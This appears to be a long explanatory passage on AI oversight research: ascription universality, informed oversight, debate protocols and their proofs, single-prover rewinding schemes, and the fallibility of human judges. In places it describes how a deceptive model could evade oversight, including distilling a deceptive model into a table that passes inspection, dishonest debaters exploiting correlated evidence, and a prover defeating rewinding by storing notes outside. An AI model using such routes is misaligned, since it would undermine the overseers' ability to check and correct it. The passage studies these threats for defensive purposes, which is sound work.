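A reply showed that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the overseer and the model both know that one difficult quantity, Z[0], is 0 and another, Z[1], is 1. The observer knows neither but has secretly chosen Y = 1. Let X be Z[Y], which is therefore 1. The overseer doesn't know Y, so its estimate of X is 0.5, and the observer learns nothing from it. But if the observer also learns that the overseer believes Z[1] is 1, the observer knows that X is 1. Further information about the overseer's beliefs has changed the observer's estimate of X, so the new condition also fails unless the overseer knows Y.

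One might choose a less knowledgeable observer instead. Christiano would need to do this if he limited what the human in HCH can see, because that human could no longer use everything people know. A reader objected that, by default, it is sensible not to trust a less informed view over one's own, and that Christiano hadn't given a reason to do so. Christiano answered that we should be fairly happy if a person who knows little chemistry would expect an AI system to do well, even though the system might cause a disaster that a chemist could have foreseen. He blamed the difficulty on a deficient definition, which he expected to change before anyone built such a system.

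He would prefer a definition that didn't need an observer and referred directly to justified belief, which would separate knowledge from a lucky guess. But he has no definition of justified belief. Philosophers have long worked on very similar problems, but he thinks they haven't made enough progress for this purpose.

### Well informed or merely honest?

Evan Hubinger proposed a different reading of the same term in *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019). On his reading, a system is ascription universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information, relative to what we know, as the beliefs we could ascribe to it in any other way. A model that hides a plan fails this test, because someone who could read its internal reasoning would learn more than they could from its stated beliefs.

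Hubinger then describes how a dangerous system could pass inspection. Suppose developers record what a deceptive model would say in every situation and replace the model with a table of these answers. The table would lead to the same harmful actions without doing any reasoning, so an inspector would find no hidden beliefs. He doesn't expect anyone to build such a table, but he thinks distillation could produce something similar. Making a model's internal workings transparent might therefore not be enough if its training process remains opaque.

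Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate and that the overseer should worry about the process that produced it. In his own examples, C includes both the search for a program and the program it finds. An overseer that saw only the finished model would find the definition much easier to satisfy but might miss the deception.

A reader asked in *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* why Hubinger's definition, which seems to measure one system's honesty, should bear on whether one system knows more than another. An automatic streetlight would be useless as an overseer, yet it appears to satisfy the definition. If the light is on, it "believes" that it is dark outside, and there is nothing else to learn about its beliefs.

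The reader's best guess was that Hubinger's definition describes the system under review, which is a sensible way to reconcile the two. If a model honestly states everything it knows, the overseer can ask it and only needs to be capable enough to understand the answers. The more a model conceals, the more capable the overseer has to be. The overseer itself has to be honest and also know what the model knows.

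### An estimator that can't predict its own errors

Later work by Christiano at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes a related idea more precise in a narrower setting. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, study a hypothetical algorithm, G, that estimates the value of a mathematical expression Y from a formal argument π. As ARC explains in its summary, both the expression and the arguments have to be formally specified. The researchers argue that such an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. In its simplest form, the principle is

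G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

Suppose G estimates a long sum at 100 but, when given the same argument and asked about its error, estimates that the true value is 5 higher. Then G should have said 105 in the first place.

This equation has the same form as the rewritten condition for epistemic dominance, in which the observer expects the overseer's error to be zero on average. But here G estimates its own error, so no outside observer is needed. And because Y is a mathematical expression, nobody has to work out what a neural network believes. These changes also remove the comparison with another system, so an estimator could satisfy the equation with a poor argument and still know far less than the model an overseer would have to check.

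## What does a debate proof require of its judge and debaters?

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, can define competence without referring to anyone's beliefs. In its proofs about debate, a judge is weak if it has little time or can ask few questions, and a debater is strong if it can carry out a long computation. The theorems establish how weak the judge can be while the honest side still wins.

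Theorists measure computing time in steps and compare it with n, the length of the question in bits. They treat a polynomial limit such as n³ as feasible and an exponential one such as 2ⁿ as infeasible. For a question of 100 bits, n³ is a million steps and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Because human judgement isn't a program whose steps can be counted, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents it as an oracle. The oracle takes a question and returns yes or no in a single step, and nobody can see how it reaches its answer. The task is a procedure M, which may be a set of plain-language instructions, and M consults the oracle wherever it requires human judgement.

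The judge's queries represent questions answered by real people, whom developers have to pay for each answer. The debaters instead predict what people would say from what the models learned in training, so their queries use only computing time. The debaters must therefore predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this requirement may overestimate what debaters can do.

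### A million steps and one check

Suppose a bank asks a model to go through 1,048,576 customer complaints and add £10 to a running total for each one that is justified. Deciding whether a complaint is justified takes human judgement, so every step includes one query to the oracle. The model, as proposer, counts one complaint that wasn't justified and reports a total of £4,000,010 instead of £4,000,000. A second model, the opponent, disputes the result.

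The proposer must state the running total after the first 524,288 complaints. If that figure is wrong, there is an error in the first half. If it is right, there must be one in the second half, because the final total is wrong. The opponent picks a half, the proposer states the total at the midpoint of that half, and so on. Each exchange halves the disputed stretch, so twenty exchanges reduce it from 1,048,576 (2²⁰) complaints to one.

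If the opponent always picks correctly, the disputed stretch begins with a right total and ends with a wrong one, so the proposer eventually has to defend a false step. It might claim that complaint 700,001 raised the total from £2,670,000 to £2,670,010. The judge reads that complaint, decides that it isn't justified, and rules for the opponent. If the proposer had given the right total, it could have answered truthfully throughout, and the step the judge checked would have been correct whichever stretches the opponent picked.

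The judge only needs to check one step correctly. It never reads the other 1,048,575 complaints and doesn't have to work out which of them matters.

The opponent needs to find the error, so at each exchange it has to tell whether the proposer's figure is right. The obvious way is to process all the complaints itself. If the proposer has made only one error, an opponent that chooses the wrong half even once removes that error from the dispute, and the proposer can then finish truthfully and win. An opponent that chose the right half 90% of the time would get all twenty choices right only about 12% of the time.

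### What a fast judge can decide

Irving and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind in 2018. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. Which problems H can decide depends on how many statements it reads.

| Statements before the verdict | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
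| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number polynomial in n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the debaters make no statements, the judge must solve the problem alone. If they make one, the judge checks a solution that someone else found. If they make two, the proposer needs a statement x that convinces the judge whatever the reply y. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

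The judge can be far less capable than the debaters, as in a debate over how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The proposer gives a total and a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong but the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must also be wrong, and the opponent points to it. They then split that half in the same way. After 1,000 exchanges they are arguing about one number, and the judge has only had to add and subtract before testing whether that number is prime.

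The debaters have a much harder job. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting these primes would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could ever complete. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe their results as analogies and don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, a weak judge need not limit a system trained by debate.

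### Keeping the honest side's work feasible

Real models have limited computing power, and assuming unlimited power could hide an advantage for the dishonest debater, because a false claim may be quick to make but take too long to refute. Doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, limits how much work the judge and the honest debater must do.

Suppose the procedure M takes T steps and needs S bits of memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that halving lets the honest debater win with about T log T steps of work. The judge needs about S log T steps, plus a number of oracle queries that stays constant however long the computation is. In the complaints example, the honest debater does about 20 million steps of work, while the judge handles twenty running totals and reads one complaint.

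The general guarantee has the same two parts as in prover-verifier games, completeness and soundness, but states them as probabilities:

- If the claim is true, P(judge accepts) ≥ c, whatever the opponent does.
- If the claim is false, P(judge accepts) ≤ s, whatever the proposer does.

Here c is above 1/2 and s is below it. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins.

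The proof's guarantee holds whatever the proposer does, even if it uses unlimited computing power. An honest opponent therefore doesn't have to be as capable as the proposer. It has to be able to carry out the disputed computation, and the proposer gains nothing from being better at other tasks.

A version with cross-examination requires even less of the judge. The proposer writes out a record of the whole computation, the opponent names one step, and the judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on. The debaters and the judge can also question separate copies of each model. Developers can create such a copy by removing the earlier messages from the model's context, which makes it harder for the copy to keep a lie consistent with the model's earlier statements.

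People don't always agree, so the researchers also allow the oracle to answer at random with fixed probabilities. In their example, the proposer is a model reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. The opponent disputes this prediction, and human raters examine the study. If close to three-quarters of them see the flaw, the proposer wins.

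This protocol guarantees c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation, provided that small changes in the oracle's probabilities have only a limited effect on the result. That number can still be very large. With the protocol's figures, the judge would need about 20 million human answers on the disputed step, even in the favourable case where the final probability shifts by no more than the oracle's probabilities do. A tighter proof would probably need far fewer, so the current theorem is not a good basis for estimating how many answers a debate would need in practice.

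The opponent's competence matters even more after training, when developers would continue to run the debate without a human judge. They would trust the proposer's answer unless the opponent pointed out a flaw, so if the opponent missed one, there would be no judge to catch it.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate covers only arguments that people could have checked in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that, for a large software change, the proposer would have to document how and why every part of the code works. Breaking a claim into a few subclaims and expanding only the disputed one would take much less work. But this recursive kind of debate has a serious weakness, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

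Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest proposer claims that x is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the proposer divides the numbers up to the square root of x into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. One of these subclaims is false. Both debaters can use a quick calculation, the Miller–Rabin test, to learn that x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Much of modern encryption relies on the difficulty of finding them.

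The opponent knows that the argument is flawed but can't identify which range contains the factor. If it guesses, it has a 1% chance of choosing the right range, and then it has to guess again within that range. The proposer doesn't know where the factor is either, so an opponent with access to everything the proposer knows would do no better. Solving the informed oversight problem therefore wouldn't solve this one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

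Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, changes who has to find the mistake. The proposer, now called the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then has to pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither model can locate the flaw, the estimator wins.

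In the example, the estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and give each range a 1% chance of being the one. These estimates imply that x isn't prime. The prover can pick a range and say that 1% is too high. The prover will usually be right, but the estimate is off by only one percentage point. If they divide that range into another 100 and repeat the process, the error is about a hundredth of a point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so the prover receives almost none.

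A person is involved only in the last round, where the judge compares the estimator's probability with a human verdict on one small claim. In earlier rounds, the prover earns rewards for predicting how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its previous ones. Later rounds count for more, so an estimator that lies in every round eventually loses more than it gained.

The estimator doesn't need to know where the error is, but its probabilities have to be good enough that the prover can't tell, on average, how they differ from the truth. This closely resembles the condition for informed oversight, which is that the agent can't predict the errors in the overseer's scores.

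Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists and needs only somewhat more computation than the prover. Its size grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q),

where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 128 when q is 2, but about 11 billion when q is 10. In the example with 100 ranges the right probabilities are obvious, but the general guarantee would be useless for an argument with that many parts. The proof also builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so developers would have to hope that training finds an equally good estimator.

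The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and it needs a stable argument, roughly one whose conclusion can't be overturned by small errors about the subclaims. The July 2026 version corrects the original preprint's definition of stability. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when it is right, which makes the system less useful but doesn't let false claims through. However, the protection against false claims holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one.

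### An opponent that knows only the structure

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) requires even less of the opponent. It must understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but it doesn't need to know or even estimate which of them are false.

Suppose a model claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it, and it identifies 66 that it says do. If a majority doesn't support the assumption, at most 49 papers do, so the model must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random, without having read any of the papers, has a chance of at least 17 in 66, or about 26%, of picking one the model is wrong about.

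If the model counts only 50 of the 99 papers as supporting the assumption, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority. A random choice might then have only a 2% chance of finding it. The protocol therefore lets the opponent show that the argument is too sensitive to single mistakes, and if the opponent succeeds, the proposer loses at once. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ calculated from the structure of the argument. The opponent can choose subclaims so that its chance of hitting a mistake is at least 1/ρ in each round, and therefore at least 1/ρᵈ after d rounds.

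With ρ = 4 and five rounds, one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates would expose it with 99% probability, and each could require one human judgement. That is a lot of work for the judge, but far less than the 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, judgements needed to check every subclaim at the bottom of a five-level argument in which each claim splits into 99 parts.

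Comparing this with the complaints example shows how much a more capable opponent reduces the work. An opponent that knows where the error lies needs one debate and one human judgement, while one that knows only the structure of the argument needs thousands. Li and colleagues also prove that the larger number can't be reduced much. If the only way to get people's judgements is to ask for them, the opponent and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ queries, however they divide the work.

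Their protocol also works for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average. It makes honesty the best strategy for both sides whatever the other side does, while an estimator has to adapt its probabilities to a particular prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they haven't trained any models with the protocol. The honest proposer still needs to be able to answer every subclaim in its argument.

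### How much of the debate the judge must read

These results count the judge's time and the questions it asks people. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues instead count how many bits of the debate and the question the judge has to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity (DQC) as the smallest number of bits that suffices.

Suppose the judge could settle a debate by running a checking program made of m simple operations, each combining two bits into one. Instead of running it, the judge has the proposer write down the result of every operation. The opponent names one operation whose stated result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the opponent's answer, which takes log₂ m bits, and then the two inputs and the result, so

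DQC ≤ log₂ m + 3.

For a checking program of about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits, and 20 of those only tell it where to look.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to prove that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, a number that grows in proportion to log n. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by also giving the computer advice of polynomial length, which must be the same for every question of a given length.

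The judge can't read much less than this. A reader that looks at ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those it has already read, can reach only about 2ˡ different positions across all possible inputs. If the answer depends on all of a million bits, the judge has to read at least 20 of them. Letting the judge choose at random reduces this minimum by at most about three bits.

The researchers say that inputs of a million bits need only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Their formula gives that figure only when the checking program is about as long as the input. If the program needed n² operations (a trillion for an input this size), the judge would read 43 bits, which is still very few.

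However, reading 20 bits is a much narrower skill than judging a complaint. The theorem concerns precisely defined problems and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. The researchers leave open what happens with ordinary debaters, or when the verdict depends on human values. The result is good evidence that a judge can ignore almost all of a debate, but it doesn't show that a person can make the one remaining judgement.

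### Why the proofs have to work with an oracle

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The judge sends the prover random challenges, and a prover that has lied will almost certainly contradict itself. This theorem, written IP = PSPACE, covers the same problems as debate but needs only one model, so the opponent might seem unnecessary.

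The proof depends on knowing the computation's internal steps. It rewrites the computation as an algebraic formula and then uses the formula's value at points that the computation itself would never reach. A known formula can be evaluated at those points. But if one step is a person's opinion of a complaint, the judge might have to ask what that person would think of a complaint in which one of the binary digits is 5. The human-judgment oracle is not defined for such an input, and nobody can write down the formula it follows to calculate a value instead.

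A proof relativizes if it still works when every party can consult an arbitrary oracle. Shamir's theorem doesn't relativize, and neither does the PCP theorem, which lets a judge check a specially encoded proof by reading three random bits of it. The debate theorem of 2018 does relativize, because halving never requires anyone to look inside a step. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers interactive proofs irrelevant to AI safety if they don't relativize.

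Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that a single prover can't in general replace debate when an oracle is present. The complaints example shows why. The proposer's total is wrong because of one complaint in a million, and only a person reading that complaint would notice. A judge that checked 1,000 complaints at random would find it about 0.1% of the time, whereas an honest opponent would direct the judge to it.

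### Doing without the opponent

Debate needs one of the two models to argue for the truth, and developers may have no model they can trust to do so. To avoid relying on an opponent, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) give protocols with a single prover for two special cases.

In one of them, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the bank only wants to know whether it owes at least £3.9 million. The true total is £4,000,000, so a proposer that answers no has to be wrong about more than 10,000 complaints, or nearly 1% of them. The judge can find at least one of these errors with 99% probability by checking about 480 complaints at random. In general, the number of checks needed depends mainly on 1/ε, not on the number of complaints.

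The prover could cheat if it waited to see which answers the judge asked for and made only those correct. To prevent this, the protocol requires the prover to send short summaries of its answers, called checksums, in advance. When some questions to the oracle depend on earlier answers, the judge must repeat the procedure level by level, which takes more checks and more time. A faster version uses cryptography instead, but is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

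The second case makes no assumption about the computation but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple kind of formula. One query is then enough. Developers can convert a database into this form, but there is no obvious way to convert a person's judgement.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) greatly reduces the judge's work in the robust case. The method relies on developers being able to save the model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model answers each question without memory of the others, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. It is as if the model had written down all its answers before the questioning began.

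The judge must read a description of the computation once, and can then check many inputs. The time each check takes depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, and hardly at all on the length of the computation. The guarantee requires no trusted model or cryptography, and it holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. But it fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the developers don't restore. For example, an agent could leave itself notes in an outside file or on a website.

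Guan and colleagues tested the method with an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier recognises handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and Irving and colleagues used a similar one as the judge in a small 2018 debate experiment. The largest computation made about 67 million queries to the oracle. The judge made about 76, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result.

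Such a small number of random checks can give that much certainty only if roughly 30% of the oracle's answers would have to be wrong to change the result, which means these computations were extremely robust. The saving in time was also much smaller than the saving in queries. The judge was faster than running the computation directly only when the computation made more than about seven million oracle calls, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. The reduction in queries would matter far more if each query meant asking a person.

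### Where the demand for capability goes

A judge can therefore be far weaker than the proposer if it gets its few steps right, but something else has to make up for what the judge can't do. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent must be able to repeat the whole computation. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent must assign probabilities whose errors the prover can't predict. Protocols that require less of the opponent, or remove it, work only if the proposer can break its claim into parts so that no single mistake decides the outcome.

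The bank program with the double withdrawal is hard to break down like this. If the program is safe only when no two of its 2,000 lines conflict, the claim that it is safe has 1,999,000 parts, one for each pair of lines, and a single conflicting pair makes it false. An opponent that chose pairs at random would find the conflicting pair, lines 640 and 1,410, about once in two million attempts. To do better, it has to understand the code well enough to find the conflict.

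Otherwise, the proposer has to find a different argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model defending its code could supply many tests of the same behaviour, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any single test. The judge would need to check only one or two. But the proposer would have to think of testing two simultaneous withdrawals, or the opponent would have to notice that no test covered them.

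## What do the proofs leave out about human judges?

In a debate over a million complaints, the judge may have to read only one complaint and decide whether it is justified. The proofs don't cover the case where the judge gets that one wrong. Doubly-efficient debate treats every answer from the human-judgement oracle as correct, so a complaint is justified if the person who reads it says it is. This definition allows for a human judge who is slow or expensive, but it rules out an incompetent one.

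Allowing people to disagree doesn't change this. If three-quarters of raters see a flaw in a study of caffeine, then 3/4 counts as the correct probability, even if the study is sound and the raters misunderstood it. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the real oracle is likely to be flawed. They leave open whether debate could still work if people were wrong about a limited set of questions or a random selection.

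### A judge who can get a check wrong

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this idealisation. In its setup, one person questions a language model about a fixed claim that is true or false as a matter of fact. In the main example, a conference organiser checks the model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement for the schedule, such as that the speaker Lee isn't in two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the records.

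Two error rates describe the organiser's competence in a round:

- q is the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly.
- 1 − c is the highest chance that the person carries the check out wrongly, so c is the lowest chance that they do it correctly.

In the worst case, a check that the person gets wrong always passes. The chance that a false claim survives one round is therefore at most

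q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check, and accepts it once the product of the q̄ values for the checks it has passed is at most a chosen limit δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the model replies.

Each extra check also adds another chance of rejecting a true claim. If the rates stay the same, a true claim passes n rounds with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, where a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate reply.

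Suppose q is 0.2, the honest model always replies adequately, and the reviewer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. The guarantees for two reviewers are as follows.

| Checks | False claims accepted, c = 0.98 | True claims accepted, c = 0.98 | False claims accepted, c = 0.90 | True claims accepted, c = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 21.6% | at least 98.0% | at most 28.0% | at least 90.0% |
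| 2 | at most 4.7% | at least 96.0% | at most 7.8% | at least 81.0% |
| 3 | at most 1.0% | at least 94.1% | at most 2.2% | at least 72.9% |

A reviewer who carries out 98% of checks correctly can meet both targets with any number of checks from 2 to 11. For a reviewer who manages 90%, no number of checks guarantees both, because two may let through too many false claims and three may already reject too many true ones. The reviewer might do better than the guarantee in practice.

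The numbers are much worse if each check covers only a small part of the claim. Suppose a schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements. A random check finds the problem 1% of the time, so q is 0.99. With c at 0.9, a schedule would have to pass 332 checks in a row before the organiser could accept it with δ at 5%, so it would be quicker to go through all 100 requirements. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule would also be practically zero. Even an organiser who made one mistake in a thousand checks would be guaranteed to accept just 74% of correct schedules.

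The organiser may also want to follow up something suspicious in a reply, but this gives the model some influence over where the organiser looks. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow such questions only if each round has a fixed chance of being a random check instead. They assume the follow-up questions catch nothing, so if half the rounds are random checks, the review takes about twice as long.

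Breaking a large check into small ones can still help. In another of their examples, a reviewer checks the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The reviewer could redo the whole multiplication or run five quick random tests. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time. Redoing the multiplication without mistakes would catch every wrong product, but the reviewer in the example does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of wrong products could get through. With the five quick tests, each done correctly about 99% of the time, at most 3.3% of wrong products get through, and the reviewer accepts at least 91.1% of right products.

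This comparison depends on assumptions about how much mental effort each method takes. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed effort of the full multiplication, that method accepts at most 3.4% of wrong products and accepts more of the right ones than the quick tests do.

Nobody has yet measured these rates in people. The theorem requires c to hold at every point in the conversation, so measuring an average success rate wouldn't be enough. It must hold even where a dishonest model supplies accurate records but lays them out so confusingly that the person misreads them.

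Simulations with models as reviewers suggest how much error rates can vary between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to graduate-level science questions and accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones unchanged. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. These figures aren't estimates of q or c, because Haiku chose its own questions instead of following the organiser's procedure.

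### How small errors add up

A judge who is slightly wrong about many questions can be badly wrong about the conclusion. When doubly-efficient debate allows people's answers to vary at random, it deals with this by requiring the procedure to be K-Lipschitz. Let O and O′ be two oracles whose chances of answering yes differ by at most ε on every question. The requirement is that

|P(procedure says yes with O) − P(procedure says yes with O′)| ≤ K × ε.

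Suppose a procedure asks 100 questions and approves a plan only if every answer is yes. It always approves if each answer is certain to be yes, but only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) if each answer has a 99% chance of being yes. Lowering each answer's chance of being yes by one percentage point therefore lowers the approval rate by 63 points. K for this procedure is 100. If the procedure used a majority vote, the same change would make almost no difference.

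The number of human answers that the judge needs on a disputed step grows with K², from 20 million when K is 1 to about 200 billion when K is 100.

The condition also limits the damage from some human errors. If O represents what careful people would say and O′ what tired raters actually say, the result changes by at most Kε, where ε is the largest difference between O and O′ on any question. But if tired raters always get even one question wrong, ε is 1 and the condition no longer limits the damage.

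The stability condition in prover-estimator debate is similar. In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

however the errors are related. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority takes errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If people misjudge each study 5% of the time, the conclusion will be wrong at most 20% of the time.

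The protocol needs stability only so that an honest prover can win, but the same definition shows how human errors could grow. In an argument with five levels, each with ρ = 4, the chance of error could grow by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024. People would have to misjudge fewer than about 1 in 10,000 claims at the bottom to guarantee an error rate below 10% at the top. This is the worst case, and independent errors would usually raise the error rate at the top far less.

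### Evidence that fails together

Redundant evidence seems to be an obvious protection against errors. Suppose that five tests bear on whether the bank program is safe, each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the judge goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three tests are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9%. Now suppose that all five tests assume that withdrawal requests arrive one at a time, that this assumption fails in 10% of cases, and that the tests are otherwise reliable. When the assumption fails, all five are wrong together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. A reviewer who spot-checks any one test will find a 10% error rate in both situations.

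*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post whose author says that no specialist has checked it, works through this problem. It uses a standard result about averages. If the errors of n pieces of evidence have a correlation of r with one another, they reduce random error only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent pieces would. With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand pieces count as about 91, and no number of pieces can count as more than 100. With a correlation of 0.77, which is what *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found for three models' forecasting errors, no number of similar models would count as more than about 1.3.

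A blind spot that affects only some items can do more harm than one that affects every item, which the post suggests is the worst case. Suppose that one-sixth of the time, three of the five tests, chosen at random, are wrong together. Each test is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 16.7% of the time. The majority of five such tests can't be wrong more often than this, so the majority vote is stable with ρ = 5/3.

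The post criticises the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, which used independent evidence to make arguments stable. The new definition allows for shared errors, so the mathematics no longer depends on independence. But a judge who believes the tests are independent will still be far too confident in what most of them show. A dishonest debater can also choose evidence with a common weakness, which the judge won't find by checking each item separately. The post suggests estimating the correlation from a debater's past record, but concedes that a patient debater could build a good record first.

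### Bias before any debate begins

Asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper and several of the later proofs, describes debate and amplification as faster ways to evaluate a very large computation. The slow way would be to ask people about every branch of the argument. Developers need to know whether the slow method's result would be safe, even with some errors in it, and whether training with debate actually produces such a result. Irving points out that systematic human bias can make the slow method unsafe, however good the debate is.

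In the complaints example, the right total is £4,000,000 because 400,000 complaints are justified and each is worth £10. Suppose that people wrongly dismiss 5% of the justified complaints because they are badly written. If people read every complaint, they would reach a total of £3,800,000. When a debater reports £4,000,000, its opponent only has to direct the judge to one of these badly written complaints, which the judge will wrongly dismiss. The debate therefore rewards the wrong total even though it works as designed.

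Irving is particularly concerned about plans to use scalable oversight for safety research done by AI systems, because people like to believe that new safety schemes will work. He thinks some protocols may withstand certain kinds of systematic error, but says the problem needs much more work.

Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, which shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and suggests that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested panels of model judges that discussed their verdicts. In panels of identical models, minority judges who started out right gave up their answers more often than minority judges who started out wrong corrected theirs, even when the judges who were right were more confident. In mixed panels, the pattern reversed. This gives some support for diversity, but none of the panel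 methods significantly improved the models' accuracy.

### Must the judge understand the subject?

The proofs also assume that a debate can end with a question the judge can answer. Critics object that some subjects may be too unfamiliar for this. A person from 1800 would struggle to judge whether a time traveller had played an online video game that morning, because the traveller would first have to explain electricity, computers and the internet. Other subjects, such as string theory, may be too hard for most judges however long the explanation.

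Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the judge only needs to find the true claim more plausible than the false one at the point the debaters dispute, and doesn't have to understand the whole subject. Each debater has to choose which part of the other's case to attack, so the debate follows a single path through the argument. Shah accepted that the judge must have some minimum ability.

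The critic then asked what would happen if a simple false explanation were more appealing than a complicated true one. If present-day physics were badly mistaken, for example, a dishonest debater could argue within the familiar theory and sound more convincing. Shah answered that the honest debater could keep pointing out where the familiar theory fails and introduce the correct one gradually, instead of having to teach it at the start. The critic largely accepted this.

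Under Shah's reply, the judge doesn't need full understanding but still has to recognise which of two claims is more plausible, which depends partly on what the judge already believes. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people who started with a false general belief, but they still sided with the false answer more than half the time. If this pattern held in training, these judges would reward lying more often than honesty. The experiment included only about 45 such judges, so their true accuracy could well be above 50%. Debate needs true arguments to have what Recchia and colleagues call "a systematic advantage in persuading the judge", and the experiment doesn't establish that advantage for people with mistaken beliefs.

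### A correct verdict with a second message

A judge who always reaches the right verdict may still form a belief that nobody has tested. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Many true facts could win the debate, and a debater may choose the ones that suggest neglected maintenance. The opponent gains nothing by disputing who was at fault, because the verdict doesn't depend on it.

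Holland and colleagues measure the extra information in a transcript as

I(Q; V | X) = H(Q | X) − H(Q | V, X),

where Q is the hidden fact, X the question under debate, V everything the judge sees, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. The result is how much the transcript reduces uncertainty about Q.

They illustrate this with a program that searches a list at random until it finds a marked entry. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in either the first half of the list or the second. The program always returns a correct entry, and the search takes the same time on average in both cases. But the entry's position lets an observer guess the arrangement with 75% accuracy. If both arrangements were equally likely at first, the answer carries 0.19 bits of information about the arrangement, which nobody asked about.

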